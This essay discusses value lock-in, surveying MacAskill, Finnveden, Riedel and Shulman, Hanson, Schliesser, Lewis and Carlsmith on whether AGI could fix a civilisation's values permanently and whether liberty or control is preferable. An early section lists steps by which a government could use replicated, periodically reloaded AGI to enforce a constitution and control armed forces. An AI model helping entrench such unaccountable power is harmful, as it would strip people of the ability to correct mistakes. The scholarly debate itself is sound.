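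The term "value lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, MacAskill finds this meaning too narrow because it excludes societies whose rulers could change them but never want to. He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. On their definition, global value lock-in happens when everyone with power comes to hold values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely ever to adopt values outside it. Governments and customs could still change within that range.

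### How one set of values could last

Lock-in would require a dominant power, a way to preserve its values exactly, and no effective rivals. Rulers have sometimes crushed their rivals. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But rulers die, and they have never been able to choose exactly what their successors will want.

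Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, might remove this limit. MacAskill summarises the argument of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman as a series of steps that a dominant government could take:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing that constitution.
2. It gives the AGI power over the army and police, which by then might consist of robots and other AI systems.
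3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time, to check that the working versions still have the same goal.

The last step would be like calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the United States Constitution means.

A ruler might also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality, then giving every post in the Politburo, the police and the army to a copy. A government could also design the next generation, whether digital or biological, to agree with it. It would not need to spy on its citizens, because it would know they would never rebel.

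Even without a world government, rivals might be unable to dislodge one another. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, the first groups to settle the galaxy could keep their shares indefinitely, and their values would shape most of what happened later.

A government would not need all these powers at the start. MacAskill describes how it could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by using ten secure years to make the next twenty secure, and those twenty to make the next forty secure. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing control in the first ten years and a 5% chance in the next twenty, and that the risk keeps halving each time the period doubles. Its chance of lasting for ever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. But if it has a 1% chance of losing control every year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Lock-in therefore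 depends on whether a regime can keep reducing its risk of failure, much as the value of preventing extinction depends on whether the danger will pass.

### Whether it could happen

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could preserve values so exactly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it, and it stops working well as the systems around it change. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs a "foom" scenario, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everyone else, and he is sceptical of such scenarios. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years.

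Hanson's examples are weaker than they look, because firms and nations change partly through new members and outside competition, which a locked-in regime would remove. A city also has no perfect copy of its founders to consult, whereas a locked-in regime could consult the original AGI. But consulting the AGI would not solve every problem. If people later created a kind of mind that nobody had imagined when they wrote the constitution, the AGI would have to decide whether such minds were citizens. After thousands of new decisions like this, the constitution might mean something its founders would have rejected.

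MacAskill also considers the objection that history has always been changing. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that history could settle too. For that, he relies on his claims about death, technology and competition. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but he later called this claim one of the weakest points in his case, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

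The philosopher Eric Schliesser argues in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how open to change a society is, and that MacAskill's claim that values are now unusually fluid fits badly with his remarks about a single global culture. Schliesser also points out that the Hundred Schools flourished in the Warring States period, when no empire controlled China, so a defender of diversity should study the institutions that prevent empires. Technology need not make values more uniform, since writing preserved ideas for thousands of years but also greatly increased their variety.

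Schliesser then quotes a premise from *AGI and Lock-in*, that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set up an institution able to defend itself and pursue its aims for millions of years. He thinks this comes close to assuming world peace. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes routes to lock-in that need no such agreement, which partly answers the objection. For example, if AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead could soon become far stronger than all the others. But lock-in would then depend on very rapid technological growth, which is also a large assumption.

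Persson and Savulescu accept that values could lock in, but doubt that longtermist values would. An ideal would first have to become popular worldwide, and most people care much more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers in the distant future. Persson and Savulescu also think harming is easier than helping. A driver could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but hardly anyone has the chance to save as many. A terrible future could therefore result from mistakes or the side effects of selfish aims, even if nobody wanted it.

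MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, by about a third. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and the case for values lasting millions of years remains speculative. Entrenching a regime for a few centuries would take much less, and *Here Are The Pathways* counts even that as lock-in. People who doubt the longest timescales can therefore still worry about lock-in, although they cannot use numbers as large as 10¹⁴ to show how much is at stake.

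### Why a civilisation's values might outweigh a life

If someone could fix a civilisation's values permanently, those values might seem to matter more than almost any one person. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live in the future whatever we do, and their lives will be better on average by a tenth of a good life under one constitution than under another, a total difference of 10¹³ good lives. If silencing a journalist would raise the chance of the better constitution by one in a billion, the expected gain would be worth 10,000 good lives.

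MacAskill also gives a reason to think longtermists have overrated preventing extinction compared with improving values. He thinks if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in our place. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are exactly 50% and independent, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If any replacement would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is then worth only a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace us.

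The conclusion about the journalist depends on adding up small chances for a vast number of people. Someone who compares claims in pairs would weigh a serious wrong to her against a one-in-a-billion chance that a given person's life will be slightly better. Constraints would also protect her, as they protect the victim in similar calculations.

Even a totalist who accepts the calculation has to know which constitution is better. MacAskill observes that the risk of a later fascist takeover might make it seem reckless not to lock in one's values, but that fascists could say the same about liberal democracy. The argument for lock-in gives every group that trusts its own values a reason to seize control before the others do, and most of those groups must be at least partly wrong.

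### The same danger as a reason for liberty

People who doubt their own values can draw the opposite conclusion from the same danger. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had locked in, we would still have slavery. Many respectable people at the time saw nothing wrong with it, and the Quaker Benjamin Lay, MacAskill's main example of a successful moral campaigner, was one of a small minority who opposed it. If today's values contain equally serious mistakes, we need people like Lay who are free to point them out.

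MacAskill therefore recommends keeping options open. His ideal is a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can work out what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. In the meantime he favours free speech and a wide variety of cultures and political systems. Schmidt and Barrett likewise suggest making institutions "better at getting better" through experiment and learning, since we cannot predict which ones will be best in the distant future.

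Suppose a council can either fix a constitution now or wait. If it acts now, there is a 60% chance that the constitution's values are sound and the future is worth 100, and a 40% chance that they contain a serious mistake and the future is worth only 10. The expected value of acting now is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. If the council waits, there is a 10% chance that a tyrant will take over and make the future worthless, but otherwise free discussion will lead to sound values. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the chance of a tyrant is 50%, that value falls to 50, so acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a tyrant is 36%.

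People who believe that values can last permanently may therefore favour either control or liberty. A council that trusts its own values and fears its successors will want to take control, while one that doubts itself and expects others to behave reasonably will want to protect dissent. Both would have less reason to care if no values could last, because later generations could correct their mistakes.

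### Whether liberty matters only because it helps us learn

The council's calculation gives no value to liberty for its own sake. Dissenters count only because they make it more likely that sound values will win. This leaves some people with little protection. Vera, for instance, wants to practise her grandmother's religion in peace. She never argues about it and will never change anyone's mind, so society might learn just as much if it closed her temple.

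Forced experiments could be a more serious problem. Researchers might learn more about two ways of life if they assigned people to them at random and forbade anyone to leave, because the results are harder to compare when people move to the community they prefer. Someone who valued liberty only as a means to moral discovery would have to consider such an experiment if it helped humanity avoid a permanent mistake.

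Better technology could also make living dissenters less useful. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines that each person will be able to run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. If simulations could find moral mistakes faster than human critics, protecting those critics would need a different justification.

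MacAskill can believe both that liberty helps us learn and that people are entitled to it. Hospital managers need nurses to be healthy so that they can care for patients, but this does not imply that the managers value them only as equipment. Kant objected to treating people *merely* as means. However, a totalist who thinks a permanent mistake would affect 10¹⁴ lives has a very strong reason to restrict liberty whenever doing so would make the mistake less likely.

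In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) suggests a better basis for protecting Vera. He quotes the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who argues that our basic interest is in not being forced into ends we find repugnant, rather than in being able to choose our ends. Vera has this interest whether or not anyone can learn from her. Schliesser thinks MacAskill assumes too readily that people should be open-minded and willing to explore new moral ideas. Wanting many values to survive so that humanity can learn from them is different from accepting that some people will always reject such exploration.

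### Whether free people would come to agree

The council's calculation assumed that free discussion would lead to sound values unless a tyrant prevented it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this. They think a near-best future is a narrow target, because getting even one important value wrong could lose most of what matters. They therefore ask whether people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it.

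Agreement today is not much evidence that people would agree about what to do with much more advanced technology. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so hedonists and desire theorists can both support a new clinic. With much more advanced technology, hedonists might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, while desire theorists would see little value in such minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who start from the same spot and walk in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

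Past moral progress may also be a poor guide to the future. Many victims of discrimination won better treatment by organising and protesting. The chickens that people kill, about 200 million a day, cannot do this, and someone could design digital minds that never complained about being servants.

The pair then argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral facts:

- If there are such facts, the correct view may seem so alien that people would not want to follow it. If believing it would force them to change their lives, they might choose not to learn what it is.
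- If there are no such facts, people will start from different feelings and decide for themselves how to reflect on them. It would be surprising if they all finished in the same place.

Advice from superintelligent AI might not help much either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are mistaken. People might use AI in the same way.

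This also affects the case for liberty. If there are no objective moral facts, dissenters cannot help everyone discover the one correct set of values. They can still point out factual mistakes and inconsistencies, but the better reason to let Vera follow her religion may be that *she* values it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in compromise. People with different values can often trade so that both sides get most of what they want. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a fairly ordinary utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach, each group gets a future it considers close to the best possible. Similarly, a few people who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well.

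Such bargains are harder when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who mainly wants to protect nature. Threats could do even more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. A dictatorship would narrow the range of moral views held by people with any power to bargain, and under majority rule, a majority could ban things that only a minority values.

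MacAskill's estimates reflect this cautious hope. In 2022 he thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it slightly after further analysis, to between 5% and 10%.

Compromise is seriously limited as a way to protect individuals, because people bargain with what they have. A group that controls many resources can get a good deal, while a person who controls nothing may get none. Vera needs a right to her temple because she may have nothing to offer in exchange for it.

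### Ruling people who are not yet born

A council that fixed its values for good might wrong later people even if it was certain of those values, right about them, and had nothing to learn from later dissenters. C. S. Lewis gave a reason to think so in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is often the power of some people over others. If one generation could use eugenics and scientific conditioning to make its descendants whatever it pleased, those descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, because they would be living out other people's choices.

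Suppose Ines is born in 2500 under a fair and humane constitution that no one can change. Its founders designed her generation to be content with it, and her life goes very well. A totalist sees nothing to regret unless another arrangement would have produced more wellbeing. Someone influenced by Lewis would say that the founders have ruled Ines all her life and made her unable even to want anything else.

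The non-identity problem is one obstacle to this complaint, since Ines would not have existed if the founders had acted differently. But if we can wrong people by failing to respect them, and ruling them in this way is disrespectful, then Ines can have a complaint even though she has gained from what the founders did.

Parents and teachers also shape children who did not choose them. Lewis thought that teachers who pass on a morality that binds them too differed importantly from planners who stand outside morality and decide what others will value. He believed in permanent moral truths that many traditions share, so he did not object to the idea that some values should last for ever. His argument therefore works best against founders who treat values as a product to design, and less well against those who sincerely believe that the same law binds them and Ines.

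Schliesser's objection about consent also applies to those founders. He says that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's legislators, although neither living nor future people have authorised them. But every generation makes laws and builds cities for people who cannot yet agree to them, so lack of consent cannot be enough to make a decision wrong. Whether later people can reverse the decision matters more. Americans today did not consent to their Constitution, but they can criticise and amend it. Ines cannot do either, which is the best basis for her complaint.

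Even so, some permanent rules would not wrong the people they bind. A law permanently banning slavery would restrict anyone who later wanted to own slaves, but no one has a claim to own another person. Lewis's concern about power even supports such a law, since it stops some people from ruling others. His argument therefore counts most strongly against removing people's ability to question their values, and hardly at all against rules that protect them from domination.

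The argument also bears on Persson and Savulescu's proposal to improve people's moral motivation, possibly by biological means. They think that without such enhancement, people will stay too partial to protect the distant future and longtermist values will not lock in. Adults who chose a reversible treatment would not be ruling anyone else, but a generation that altered all its children to share its concern for the distant future would be exercising the power that Lewis feared.

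### Fixing some rules to keep others open

MacAskill recognises that we may have to lock in certain institutions and ideas to stop someone from locking in far more. He calls this the lock-in paradox. For example, he suggests international laws to prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law prevents one company from dominating a market.

Persson and Savulescu see a danger in locking in even tolerance. A society that tolerates every attitude also tolerates people who are hostile to tolerance, and they might eventually win power and impose a much more complete lock-in. Hanson worries that an authority strong enough to impose centuries of reflection, or to limit competition between nations, would be well placed to fix its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under such an authority than under open competition.

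Leaving competition alone may not be safe either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in "Can Goodness Compete?", a talk from July 2025. He thinks the problem is hardest if the strategy-stealing assumption is false. This assumption says that agents with good values can do as well as their rivals by copying whatever works. For example, a utilitarian and an agent that wants only paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they used them in the end.

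Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false. It could fail, for example, because of what he calls locust-like value systems, which aim only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. Locusts that reached a new galaxy might burn most of it to travel to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy, or even to turn it into paperclips, could not copy the locusts without destroying what they came for. They also could not persuade the locusts to slow down, because the locusts want to burn resources. People who refuse to lie, or who stop to think about whether they are causing suffering, might have similar but smaller disadvantages.

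How bad this would be depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space warfare. A commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that it will be, so that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel confident about such matters. He also thinks a world of locusts might have some value, because they would have to be intelligent to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. But he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, despite the risk of tyranny or stagnation.

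Individuals could therefore lose the lives they value either to rivals who care only about growth or to a government that promises to protect them from such rivals. One way to reduce both dangers is to make rules about what people may do to one another permanent, while leaving people free to disagree about what is worth doing. A permanent law against slavery can still allow people to argue that the law is wrong. A law against arguing would be much more dangerous because nobody could point out any mistake it protected.

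Another way is to make rules temporary. *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open. But a government given emergency powers for ten years could use them to secure power for the next twenty, and MacAskill thinks permanent rule might begin this way. An expiry date is therefore useful only if some other body can enforce it.

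Narrow rules also need someone to interpret them. A regulator that could ban value systems that aim only to expand would have to decide whether the ban covered a religious community with large families and many missionaries. Members of that community would need a right to challenge the decision in an independent court, even if the regulator was sincerely trying to protect everyone's future.
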